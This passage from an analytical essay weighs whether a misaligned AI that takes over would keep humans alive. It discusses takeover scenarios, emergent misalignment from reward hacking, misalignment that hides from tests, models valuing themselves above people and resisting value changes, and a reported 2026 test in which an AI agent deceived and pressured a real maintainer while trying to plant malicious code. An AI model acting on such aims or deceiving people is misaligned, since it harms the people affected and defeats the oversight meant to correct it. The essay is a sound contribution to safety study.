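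Moving people into shelters would delay the AI less than keeping Earth habitable, because it wouldn't have to hold back its factories to protect the climate. The AI would still have to build enough shelters, move billions of people into them in time, and supply air, food and cooling for as long as Earth remained uninhabitable.

Brain scans would take up hardly any room. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes could record the connections in a human brain. A diamond that stored data in two kinds of carbon atom could, in principle, hold scans of the whole human population in about 130 grams. At the density of DNA, which they consider more realistic, the scans would fit in about 7 kilograms. If a computer could run a mind on the 20 watts a brain uses, running everyone would take 160 gigawatts, a fifth of what their bodies need.

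Combining these steps might require the AI to give up the least. Nesov, replying to a reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, suggested that an AI could scan everyone at once, then run them as uploads or rebuild their bodies when it was more convenient. It could then start its industrial expansion on Earth without waiting. But he noted that the AI would have to decide to preserve humanity while there was still something left to preserve. An AI that developed some regard for people only after its factories had ruined the planet would have none of these options left.

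### Yudkowsky's $77

An AI that enclosed the sun but left a gap to keep Earth in daylight would give up the fraction of the sun's light that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky multiplied that fraction by the 2024 fortune of Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury-goods company LVMH, which was about $170 billion, and got $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to give that much away, but a stranger who asked him for it would almost certainly get nothing.

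Yudkowsky was answering one claim, common among people who want AI development to go faster, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He argued that you can tell very little about what someone will buy from the size of their fortune, not that Arnault never does any good with his money. Arnault would spend $77 on an expensive biscuit if he wanted it. But if he spent $77 each on things chosen at random, he would run out of money before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people alive could feed them on a fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, so the size of the solar system would hardly matter then either.

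A reader of Nesov's essay used this comparison against him, but admitted that billionaires sometimes fund things they don't have to. Jeff Bezos, for example, recovered Apollo rocket engines from the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. Nesov answered that even billionaires and governments can't afford to solve every problem of a given kind, whereas humanity as a whole is hard to overlook and an AI could preserve it with few resources.

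Nesov points out a real weakness in the comparison. Giving $77 to everyone alive would cost Arnault about $620 billion, more than three times his fortune, so he has to turn nearly everybody down. An AI would have only one humanity to consider. That makes it more plausible that an AI with some interest in people would give up resources to keep them alive, but it doesn't make an AI with no interest in them any more likely to do so.

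Both camps accept that an AI with no motive to spare people would kill them. Greenblatt thinks everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power, didn't care about people, and had no outside incentive to keep them alive. Christiano objected that Soares's essay dwelt on what an AI might gain from people's matter and energy, when the crux was whether it would care about them even slightly. Soares replied that he had set out only to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do, and acknowledged that this alone doesn't show that everyone will probably die. The camps disagree about whether an AI would have a motive to spare people, either because it cared about them a little or because someone else would reward it for doing so.

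Because sparing people would take so few resources, hostile motives also matter more. As Christiano pointed out, even a tiny preference about people would then affect the AI's decision more than the resources it would gain or lose. That preference would save people from industrial expansion if the AI wanted them to survive, and would be enough to kill them if the AI wanted them dead.

### Impatience and races

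The figures for delay include only the loss from galaxies that move out of reach while an AI waits. An impatient AI also values an achievement less the later it comes. If that value falls by 1% for each year of waiting, the AI loses about 0.08% of everything it hopes for in a month's delay, about fifty million times the loss from the galaxies. Greenblatt thinks slight care for people could fail to save them if a month's delay reduced what the AI hopes for by much more than a millionth. A discount rate of about 0.0012% a year is enough to make the loss a millionth, and at that rate value takes nearly 60,000 years to halve. So an AI could seem extraordinarily patient by human standards and still be unwilling to wait a month for people's sake.

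An impatient AI, one that discounted the future by 1% a year, would care almost nothing about galaxies it couldn't reach for millions of years. It would mostly want what it could get in the first few centuries, beginning with the factories on Earth, which makes a takeover more dangerous if it happens. But Greenblatt points out that such an AI has less to gain from a takeover, especially a slow one, and more reason to accept a deal that people could offer it straight away. Impatience therefore also makes a takeover less likely.

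Competition can make even a patient AI act as if it were impatient. Suppose two AIs start level and each doubles its industry every year, but one loses a month moving people out of harm's way. From then on, it will have about 48.6% of the total instead of half. That loss of 1.4 percentage points is nearly a billion times the share of galaxies that an AI without a rival would lose by waiting a month. If their industries doubled every month, the AI that helped people would end up with only a third, and it might lose even that if its rival could turn a lead into a military victory. Christiano argued in a comment on Soares's essay that a few days' speed gains very little for AIs as a group but can greatly increase one AI's share.

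Two AIs that both slightly preferred people to survive could avoid this by agreeing to wait the same month, so neither would fall behind. Greenblatt therefore treats races as a reason for people to die only if the AIs can't coordinate. They would need a way to check each other's factories, and would have to agree before industry on Earth had grown too far. If only one of them cared about people, it would have to offer the other something in return for waiting. The offer could be small, because an indifferent AI that waited alongside its rival would lose only one part in sixty billion of the galaxies it could reach.

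## Whether a misaligned AI would care about humans a little

In 2023 Christiano and Soares argued online about how likely a misaligned AI would be to care slightly about people. Soares had written that AIs won't come to value other beings by default. Christiano agreed, but thought Soares and Yudkowsky were also making the much stronger assumption that there was roughly a 90% chance an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to people, and perhaps nothing.

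Christiano used "kindness" to mean respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents happen to exist. He measured a mind's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping those agents get what they want. Someone who wants the actual cows in a field to get what they want is kind in this sense, unlike someone who just likes how they look there. Soares called it "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word had too many other connotations.

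### Christiano's argument

Christiano made his case informally, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans are the only intelligent minds anyone has observed, and together they would spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker beings want.
2. Minds like ours have many separate preferences. The more there are, and the less they depend on each other, the likelier it is that a few of them are kind.
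3. Evolution and training hardly act against kindness this slight, because it takes almost nothing away from a mind's other aims.
4. Nobody has identified anything about humans that should make them vastly kinder than the AIs people are likely to build.
5. So nobody should be confident that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to people, which would make it a million times less kind than humans.

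Christiano could see arguments bringing the chance of slight kindness down to 50% or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero. He also didn't think it mattered here that nobody knows how to align an AI, since humans evolved to be kind without anyone trying to make them so.

A simple model shows how the second premise depends on the others. If an AI has *N* independent preferences, each with a probability *q* of being kind, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. With a thousand preferences, that chance is 63% if *q* is one in a thousand, but only one in a billion if *q* is one in a trillion. Having many preferences therefore helps only if kindness isn't extraordinarily rare, and the main evidence that it isn't comes from humans. An AI's preferences also wouldn't be independent, because they would all come from the same training.

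### How much humans tell us

The world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of it is about $100 million. People spend far more than that on animal shelters and nature reserves. Some of the money protects species that people find beautiful or useful, which isn't kindness in Christiano's sense. Even so, his figure of a millionth doesn't look too high.

People also spend far more on raising animals for meat than on protecting them. A participant in a later discussion concluded that a slight preference for helping humans wouldn't be enough, because the AI's other preferences could easily outweigh it. Christiano answered that people kill cows to get something they want, but wouldn't do it for an arbitrarily small gain. An AI with no use for human bodies would gain very little by killing people to speed up its industrial expansion, so even weak care could be enough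 for it to spare them.

Yudkowsky doesn't think the survival of cows is good evidence of kindness. In a Q&A after his Bankless podcast interview, recorded in the *Transcript*, he said people keep cows because cows turn grass into meat and humans can't yet design anything that does it better. He expects a superintelligence to outdo natural selection. He granted that some people do want cows and chickens to have better lives, but attributed this to the particular way humans evolved.

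Humans also vary widely in how kind they are. If only one person in ten were kind in Christiano's sense, humanity as a whole could still easily devote more than a millionth of its resources to weaker beings, but a mind resembling one person picked at random would have a 90% chance of not being kind at all. This matters if a single AI, or many copies of it, ends up in charge. Christiano would presumably reply that preferences also vary within each person, so someone who mostly ignores animals may still care about them a little.

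Another objection is that Christiano asks whether other minds will be kind only because humans happen to be kind, and any species might overrate its own quirks in this way. Christiano agreed that it would be a mistake to argue that AIs will probably like art because humans do, since people would be asking about art only because they like it themselves. But he argued that any species that built a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, whether or not the species was kind itself.

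His answer deals with the bias in choosing the question, but another bias remains. A species probably has to cooperate in large groups before it can build computers, and the instincts that make cooperation possible may also make it kind. Humans would then be better evidence about other evolved species than about AIs, which can exist without ever having needed allies. The case that AIs would be kind therefore has to rely more on the fourth premise.

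### The accidents behind human kindness

Before this exchange, Soares had argued that niceness is unnatural. Evolution made humans kind because kind people had more children, presumably by forming better alliances. But a mind can win allies without caring about them, for example by being known for honesty or by letting others inspect its reasoning. Even if it came to care, its caring could differ from human kindness in many details, such as how long its patience lasts and what kind of power corrupts it.

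Empathy may depend on an accident of brain design. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that early humans predicted each other by using their own brains as templates. They came to feel some of what they imagined others feeling, which is why people wince when they see a rock land on someone else's toe. An AI has no human body and doesn't start out with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn how humans work by learning facts about something unlike itself.

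Yudkowsky and Soares think culture mattered too. They think the Christian belief that God made all people played an important part in ending most slavery, and doubt that human morality would have developed the same way without it. They also imagine aliens who could calculate exactly how closely related they were and so never developed goodwill towards strangers. Another page of the supplement, *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?*, adds that early humans' limited ability to deceive each other was plausibly important.

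The explanation most relevant to AI is about how much information a genome can hold. The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or roughly 750 megabytes. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from the same supplement, argues that evolution couldn't fit complete instructions for lying into so little space, and that it was simpler to produce people who seemed like good friends because they were. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's parameters during training, has much more room. Meta's Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the genome. An AI that size could learn separate behaviour for very many situations without ever becoming a friend.

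Christiano had already answered a version of the genome argument. He said a shortage of genetic information can't fully explain human kindness, because humans can easily tell powerful beings from weak ones, and relatives from strangers, yet still care a little about all of them. AIs will also have imperfections, and he saw no reason why only human imperfections would lead to kindness.

Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky's long list of accidents behind human kindness weakened Yudkowsky's own argument. Whether it does depends on how the accidents combine. Suppose there are ten independent accidents, each with an even chance of happening to any given species. If kindness needed all ten, about one species in a thousand would be kind, but if any one were enough, only about one in a thousand would not be. Christiano thought the accidents looked more like separate influences that add up. If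 so, their effects tend to average out, so humans are unlikely to be an extreme case, and other minds will have different influences pushing them towards kindness.

Yudkowsky has guessed that about 5% of alien species would be nice, and he puts the chance for AIs near zero. Christiano listed influences on AIs, including training to imitate humans, who are known to be kind, and constant pressure to behave kindly. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce something other than kindness, just as evolution selected people for having children and produced people who invented condoms. Christiano found this inconsistent because Yudkowsky attributed human kindness to weaker pressures of the same sort, and those had produced care well beyond the situations that selected for it.

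Christiano's reply weakens the case for being confident that AIs will be indifferent to humans, but it doesn't show that training affects AIs as evolution affected humans. The supplement gives a plausible explanation of why learning to look friendly made humans friendly, and an equally plausible one of why it might not do the same to an AI. Nobody knows enough about evolution or training to rule out that an AI would be slightly kind.

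### Caring a little and caring completely

Yudkowsky agreed in the Bankless session that an AI would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them. But he called getting it to care even that much "basically the same problem as 100% caring". He compared it to getting an old DOS computer to run Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require someone to write all of Windows 11.

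He is right that giving a value less weight doesn't make its content any simpler. If people need an AI to care about exactly the right thing, an AI that cares a little about something slightly different won't help them. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement, emphasizes this point more and warns that an AI which behaves nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice. Whether an AI would care about humans at all is a separate question from how precise that care would have to be.

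But to care about humans completely, an AI must have the right kind of care and also put it above everything else it wants. To care slightly, it only needs some concern for them among its aims. A developer who fails badly at making human welfare an AI's main goal might still give it some concern for humans. Yudkowsky's comparison also assumes that somebody has to write the complicated part from scratch. An AI trained to predict people already contains a detailed account of what they want, so the hard part may be getting it to act on that account. In the same session he called this a "distant glimmer of hope". He doubted that anyone could easily find human morality inside the AI's knowledge, because morality isn't a distinct part of how people think.

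### Training a mind that is already intelligent

The objection Christiano found most convincing was that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly unintelligent, so their kindness was a rough habit that usually benefited them. If evolution had kept selecting them strongly as they got smarter, they might have learned exactly when kindness was useful and lost it everywhere else. Developers keep training AIs as the AIs get smarter, so any kindness the AIs have might be lost in the same way.

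Christiano didn't think this ruled out slight kindness, because training removes kindness only if it makes the AI perform worse on the training tasks. A rough calculation supports him for very small amounts of kindness. Suppose kindness lowers an AI's score by one part in a billion, while scores vary randomly by about 1% from task to task. Detecting the difference would take about (0.01 / 10⁻⁹)² = 10¹⁴ tasks, or a hundred trillion. He did accept that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap.

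By the same calculation, training wouldn't reward such slight kindness either, so the third premise only removes one reason to expect an AI to have none. Slight kindness could appear as a by-product of something training does reward, such as treating users well, or it might never appear.

After training, competition between AIs could select which values persist. If AIs build new AIs over many generations, those that seize the most resources will leave the most successors, and caring about humans won't help them do that. A patient enough AI could avoid this pressure by behaving exactly like its ruthless rivals until it had made a secure agreement with them, and only then acting on its kindness. That would preserve its values, though many people might die while it waited.

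### Whether kindness would survive reflection

An AI that could change itself might also reason its way out of caring about humans. Soares imagined an AI that was nice only when its camera showed a smiling human. If it noticed the inconsistency, it might start being nice to people it couldn't see, or it might stop being nice altogether. Small differences in how an AI settles such conflicts could lead to very different behaviour.

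Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Christiano that he expected most ideas of kindness to stop making sense on reflection. People once made sacrifices to gods and to the spirits that made crops grow. Those who stopped believing in these beings didn't feel they had become crueller, because they no longer thought there was anyone to please. Habryka thought an AI might come to see "the preferences of existing weak agents" as an equally confused idea. He thought that even he, after enough reflection, might give no special consideration to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022.

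Christiano didn't believe that humans would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing beings if they had time to think. Another participant argued that an AI that cared about people when it started to change itself would try to stay recognisably kind, since it wouldn't knowingly become something that horrified it. This is a good reason to expect an AI to avoid changes it can see are bad, but it doesn't apply to a long series of changes that each look like an improvement, which was closer to what Habryka had in mind.

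### What an AI might learn from human writing

The arguments so far apply to almost any trained mind. The AIs that companies build are mostly language models, which first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that this training, or a weakly successful attempt at alignment, might leave an AI with some concern for humanity. He compares it to the concern people would probably have for his hypothetical civilisation of octopuses.

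A reader replied that humans have treated indigenous peoples badly and failed to save species they didn't care enough about, so an AI that learned from humans might be no better. But if an AI devoted as large a share of its resources to people as people devote to endangered species, that would be more than enough to keep humanity alive. The reader's examples do weaken the idea that an AI would learn from human writing to be generous towards anyone who is in the way.

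Yudkowsky and Soares object that predicting people doesn't make an AI resemble them. An AI can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and can predict friendly people without being friendly. They add that human writing describes Hell as well as Heaven, so an AI that simply picked up preferences from whatever it read would care about both, unless something made it favour the things people speak well of.

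Developers do try to supply that bias. After a model has learned to predict text, they train it further to act as a helpful assistant and to refuse harmful requests. The objection about drunkenness applies most clearly to the model before this stage, when it can imitate a saint or a murderer equally well. Afterwards it mostly behaves like one character, who usually treats people well. The hope is that the AI really acquires some of this character's concern for people, even if it also acquires aims that its developers didn't intend.

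Whether a misaligned AI would care about humans depends partly on how it became misaligned. If it learned a distorted version of what its developers wanted, it would probably keep some concern for people. But it might instead acquire aims unrelated to anything they intended, and behave well in training only because that served those aims. Such an AI could describe human welfare perfectly and still place no value on it.

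### Narrow training that makes models hostile

Some experiments have turned the assistant character against people by accident. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes but didn't mention them. None of the examples said anything about how AIs should treat people. The trained model then gave misaligned answers to a set of open-ended questions about 20% of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect largely disappeared when the people in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

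Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews later work showing that it can also follow from reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, and even from rewards with no harmful content. Models trained on different narrow sets of bad examples change internally in nearly the same direction, apparently because general badness is easier to learn than one specific kind. Other researchers found a "toxic persona" feature inside a model that predicts and controls the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the change to narrow training eroding the internal structures behind the model's earlier alignment.

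These results partly support Christiano's view. If training on a few thousand pieces of insecure code can change how a model talks about humanity, the model seems to have learned to group kinds of good conduct together, and kinds of bad conduct together, much as human writers do. Its attitude to people comes from human ideas and isn't just an arbitrary by-product of training. But that attitude can apparently be reversed quite easily.

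Further training can make the problem harder to see. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can confine bad behaviour to particular contexts without removing it, so a model may pass general tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its original training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which models learned to cheat under realistic conditions. Standard alignment training made them safe in ordinary chats, but they still misbehaved as agents. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers gave the models documents that broke the association between cheating and being bad.

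Other models have been more resistant. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied models that had been through training meant to give them good character, and then rewarded them either for cheating or for complying with requests they would normally refuse. Extreme emergent misalignment stayed near zero. But rewarding compliance made every model take harmful actions more often in tests of agents, and it made little difference whether the earlier training had grounded the rules in values or just assigned them. Training can apparently protect a model from extreme misalignment without making its concern for people very robust.

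### How models value lives

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models value by making them choose. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they would prefer, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison with the order reversed, then fitted a model in which every outcome *x* has an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*:

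P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have equal average values, the AI picks each half the time. If the gap between the averages equals the outcomes' combined spread, it picks the one with the higher average about 84% of the time. Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better, and the largest models' preferences formed a cycle (*x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

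To compare how an AI values different lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number *N* of people in an outcome and fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b*. They used these curves to calculate how many lives of one kind the AI treated as equal to a given number of another. GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. It might deny these preferences if asked directly.

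These exchange rates are disturbing, but they aren't evidence of indifference. A life that counts for a tenth as much as another still counts for far more than a trillionth as much. The study also found that larger models tended to be more averse to gaining power by force, although some capable ones were not, and that larger models were less willing to accept changes to their values. However, the test forces a model to pick A or B, so a model can appear to value lives even if it is only repeating the answer people would approve of.

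The logarithmic curve also shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond the numbers tested. Taken literally, it implies that saving ten thousand people rather than one adds slightly more value than saving eight billion rather than a million. An AI that really valued people this way would have a strong reason to keep some of them alive, but much less reason to save the rest.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether such preferences affect what models do. They first measured how seven newer models ranked outcomes such as saving the lives of people from various countries or animals of various species. The rankings were very consistent and correctly predicted 94% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome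 the model had ranked either high or low.

Blind judges compared 8,400 pairs of texts and preferred the one written with the higher-ranked outcome at stake 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman told the models how important good work was, judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so the models were able to do better. The models also did worse work when winning would fund something plainly harmful, and those texts beat ones written with no cause mentioned 40.5% of the time.

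This is probably the closest test here of whether models act on a concern for weaker beings, since some of the prizes were animals' lives. A model that consistently ranked one species above another didn't work harder to save it. Harmful causes did affect the models' work, and the researchers had chosen those causes because developers had probably trained against them. The models' work therefore reflected what developers had deliberately trained into them, but not the preferences they revealed in choices.

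A model's choices may predict its behaviour better when the consequences are part of the decision. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose between actions with uncertain results, and found that the trade-offs implied by their choices described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did. An AI's statement that it values human life is still weak evidence of what it would give up to protect a person.

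### An attack on a real person

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented online identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, who caught the code and refused it. According to Out-Law, the institute said it had never before seen an AI, unprompted, aim such severe deception at a real person in the real world. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the agents had internet access and that the filters against cyber misuse were off. The institute reviewed 122 runs across seven models.

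The institute said it knew of no real-world harm, but it treated the attack as a serious security incident. A few days earlier, according to Out-Law, Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted that their models were behind other cybersecurity incidents.

Anthropic was most concerned by an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 made elaborate efforts to get harmful code onto PyPI, a public site that supplies most software written in Python. Anthropic found two recurring problems across its own incidents. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was reckless, meaning it was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Neither problem requires hostility. A model that mistakes real people for part of a test may harm them even if it cares about real people, and a reckless model may care about them somewhat, but too little to stop.

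### What tests of today's models can reveal

The care an AI would need to spare people is too slight for any ordinary experiment to detect. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the average win rate was uncertain by about two and a half percentage points either way, so the study couldn't have detected a motive that changed one decision in a million. Yet such a motive might be enough to save humanity if the AI controlled billions of galaxies. The attack on the maintainer doesn't rule out slight care either. At most it shows that concern for a stranger didn't outweigh completing a task, whereas an AI after a takeover would have to choose between human lives and a tiny share of its resources.

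Good behaviour by today's models isn't conclusive either. These models depend on people who can retrain them or switch them off, so even a model with no concern for humans would have a reason to treat people well. A superintelligence might also reflect on its values and change them in ways that current models can't. Researchers can test how a model treats animals or weaker AIs, which have no power over it, just as humans would have none after an AI takeover. But the model may still behave well in these tests because humans could be watching.

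The experiments are more informative about the aims that training produces. They make it harder to believe that an AI trained on human writing would have no attitude towards people. The AIs showed concern, favouritism, recklessness and hostility, and a little further training can sometimes replace one with another. Christiano's claim that trained minds have many preferences fits these results better than a confident prediction of indifference does, but the results give little assurance that those preferences would be benign.

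Soares had moved slightly in this direction by the end of the 2023 exchange. He still doubted that an AI would treat people well, but he gave more weight to the possibility that it would keep existing humans around and warp them to suit its preferences. He thought an AI's unintended drives might fairly often include caring about existing beings.

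## Whether slight care would keep actual people alive

Suppose training leaves an AI with a little concern for people, and the AI then takes over. If it spent a billionth of its resources on them, everyone could probably live. But it could prefer a world with people in it and still spend nothing on them, because it wanted something else more. It could also spend the billionth on people but do things to them that they would hate.

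### Peaches and apples

A reader of Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research thought it was a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than buying apples 1% of the time. Even someone who likes a little variety might not buy apples if they are only their tenth favourite fruit, because the first five may be enough.

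An AI that kept Earth intact might lose one galaxy. That could be a billionth of everything within its reach, but it is still about a hundred billion suns, which the AI might otherwise use. Greenblatt had treated the cases where slight care fails as exceptions. The reader thought these cases were the rule, and that slight care would fail unless the AI had some extra feature, such as a strong drive for variety or goals with diminishing returns.

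The same reader added that a preference can show up in a quick choice and disappear in a long plan. Suppose a model picks "a preserved Earth" 10% of the time when someone asks what to do with a galaxy. If preserving Earth takes five steps and the model makes that choice again at each one, it will finish about once in a hundred thousand attempts. This is a reason to be cautious about the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure how models value lives. The argument applies less to an AI that decides once and sticks to its decision, as an AI able to take over the world presumably could.

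Greenblatt answered that by slight care he meant that the AI would give up between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources for people, even after learning how rich it was. He called the attitude in the fruit example a slight preference instead, and agreed that the size of the universe could overwhelm it. His answer makes slight care sufficient to keep people alive more or less by definition, but leaves open how likely an AI is to care in that way.

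One participant in the discussion replied that it is "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to give each thing it cares about a fixed share of its resources. Humans do behave like this, for example when they offer about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity and usually regard it as a mistake. The participant argued that an advanced mind that thought this way in general would lose many of its abilities.

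### A price of four galaxies

Nesov estimates that four billion galaxies are reachable. If sparing humanity used up a billionth of them, an AI would lose four galaxies, about as many as it would lose by delaying its expansion for five years.

An AI might value galaxies linearly, so that the last one is worth as much to it as the first. Suppose it scores one point for every galaxy it uses for its own aims, and *V* points if humans survive. It scores 4,000,000,000 if it kills everyone and 3,999,999,996 + *V* if it gives up four galaxies to spare them, so it spares them only if *V* is greater than 4. With *V* equal to 1, it would give up tens of billions of stars to save humanity, but it kills everyone because saving them would take four galaxies.

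Now consider an AI that divides its galaxies between its own aims, which get *x*, and humans, who get *y*. It maximises

(1 − *w*) log *x* + *w* log *y*

where *w* is the weight it puts on humans. One more galaxy adds (1 − *w*)/*x* to its score if it keeps the galaxy and *w*/*y* if humans get it. The best division makes these equal, which gives *y* = *w*(*x* + *y*). Humans receive the share *w* of everything, however much there is. If *w* is a billionth, they get exactly the four galaxies they need.

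If the universe turned out to be ten times larger than the two AIs had thought, and sparing humanity still took a billionth of it, the amount would rise from four galaxies to forty. The share-based AI would give up the forty. A linear AI with *V* equal to 10 would have given up four galaxies but not forty, so the discovery could lead it to kill everyone.

The logarithm makes the second AI look safer than it is. As *y* approaches zero, log *y* falls without limit, so the formula treats leaving humans with nothing as infinitely bad. Replacing log *y* with log(1 + *y*) removes that infinite penalty. An AI with *w* at one billionth would then give humans about three galaxies instead of four, and one with *w* at one ten-billionth would give them none. Slight care is more effective when an AI's aims have diminishing returns, but it still doesn't guarantee that humans get anything.

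A shorter delay could change the linear AI's decision. With *V* equal to 1, it would refuse a five-year delay but accept a one-month delay, which loses about a fifteenth of a galaxy. Greenblatt suggested that the AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, pause while it moved people into them, and then resume building. On his estimate, the pause would be short enough for even this AI to accept.

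A reader on Redwood Research's site proposed a scoring system in which the AI loses one point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, far more than it would gain from the solar system, so the reader concluded that it would slow its expansion to avoid killing them. But eight million stars are worth the same number of points, and at the rate of loss used above, the AI would lose that many by delaying about an hour. To justify a month's delay, it would have to value each person roughly as much as a star.

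### Which motives would pay

An AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged is the hardest case. Greenblatt accepts that it wouldn't spare anyone, because humans merely happened to be using the matter first. One reader imagined an AI that wanted as much computation as possible, and estimated that a kilogram of matter could perform 10³⁵ operations a second. If a comfortable human life takes up matter weighing a hundred times as much as the person, each second of that life uses matter that could have performed about 10³⁹ operations, which would take all of today's computers together about three billion years.

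The rest of the AI's matter would be just as productive, and eight billion people at eight tonnes each would tie up only about a hundred-billionth of the Earth's mass. The figure of 10³⁹ would be decisive for an AI that valued resources linearly and had no special regard for humans, but it would hardly affect one that gave them a fixed share.

An AI can give fixed shares without being irrational. The AI in the example chooses consistently, and it could count processors or enemy missiles as accurately as any other AI while pursuing its aims. It is harder to say whether training produces such aims. The reader with the peaches thought that fixed shares described some human behaviour, and minds whose parts bargain like parties in a parliament, but were a poor fit for ordinary AIs trained by reward. Training doesn't settle the question, because no task gives a model a choice between three billion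 galaxies and four billion. Greenblatt thought it plausible that a superintelligence's preferences wouldn't be entirely linear, though they might also be very inhuman.

Developers might be able to influence this. The philosopher Will MacAskill, interviewed on Rob Wiblin's podcast, wants them to train AIs to be very risk-averse. In standard choice theory, a risk-averse AI values each extra galaxy less than the one before. If value grew logarithmically with the number of galaxies, the AI would consider 63,000 guaranteed galaxies as good as a coin toss between all four billion and just one. A linear AI, which values every galaxy equally, would need two billion. The risk-averse AI would also value its last four galaxies much less, so a small fixed value on human survival could be enough to keep people alive. But risk aversion wouldn't make an AI care about human survival. It would also make the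 AI less willing to gamble on a takeover, so the AIs that do take over may more often be linear ones, for which slight care makes the least difference.

Another reader pointed out that an AI that gives fixed shares of its resources to the things it cares about could care about an enormous number of things as much as it cares about humans. If it set aside 1% of its resources for a hundred million minor interests, each would get a ten-billionth of the total, enough to cover a delay of about six months. With ten billion such interests, each would get a trillionth, enough for about two days. Humans could still survive on that if the AI was quick, or willing to upload them.

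Respect for beings who already exist works differently from all of these. Greenblatt said that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or wipe out aliens for their resources when leaving them alone would take so little. They wouldn't decide this by comparing the aliens with the best thing they could build from the same atoms. An AI could value each additional galaxy as much as the last and still refuse to kill for them.

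But people's refusal to kill for a galaxy is among their strongest commitments, so it is poor evidence of what a much weaker commitment would do. An AI with a thousandth as much respect for people might refuse to kill eight billion of them for a few more acres but do it for several hundred billion stars. This respect would save humanity only if the AI treated it as a rule or had much more of it than "slight" suggests.

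Even an AI that wanted to keep people alive might never get round to it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations hardly ever do a good job of very small priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these need few resources, because each one still takes attention and planning. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail in this way, since an AI running a massive industrial expansion might be better at handling such priorities.

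### Wishes, a baby and some fish

An AI that set aside resources for people would still have to decide what to do for them. In a 2023 argument with Christiano, Soares objected that the kindness Christiano described, which Soares called pseudokindness, could mean many things. An AI might use a trillionth of its resources to satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, and perhaps only the most careful wishers would end up alive and well. Soares also asked whether an AI that satisfied a baby's current preferences would let the baby grow up.

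His other example concerned human kindness. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish, but not if the same $5 could instead help them eventually become higher beings and learn the meaning of friendship. He expected humans to treat young alien civilisations similarly, teaching them about friendship instead of simply giving them what they wanted. He therefore doubted that even humans were kind in Christiano's sense.

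An AI may be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on beings like us, but if it prefers some altered version of us, it will spend that share on the altered version instead of on existing people.

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even people who love nature might, if they could, get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive, or at least have them administer an anaesthetic. Their wish to preserve nature mixes with their other values. An AI's wish to preserve humans would likewise mix with its other preferences, and it would probably want to edit them. The supplement lists several more ways in which an AI could care about people a little and still do badly by them. Greenblatt's definitions of death place them under different endings:

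| What the AI does | What happens to people | Ending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grants any wish within a small budget, without safeguards | Somebody wishes for humanity's destruction | Extinction |
| Separates people and gives each one limited wishes | All but the most cautious ruin their minds or lives | Permanent disempowerment |
| Satisfies every apparent preference on a small habitable world | Spite and vengeance flourish along with love | Permanent disempowerment |
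| Governs by the values of the 2020s for ever | People outgrow the rules but can't change them | Permanent disempowerment, perhaps in comfort |
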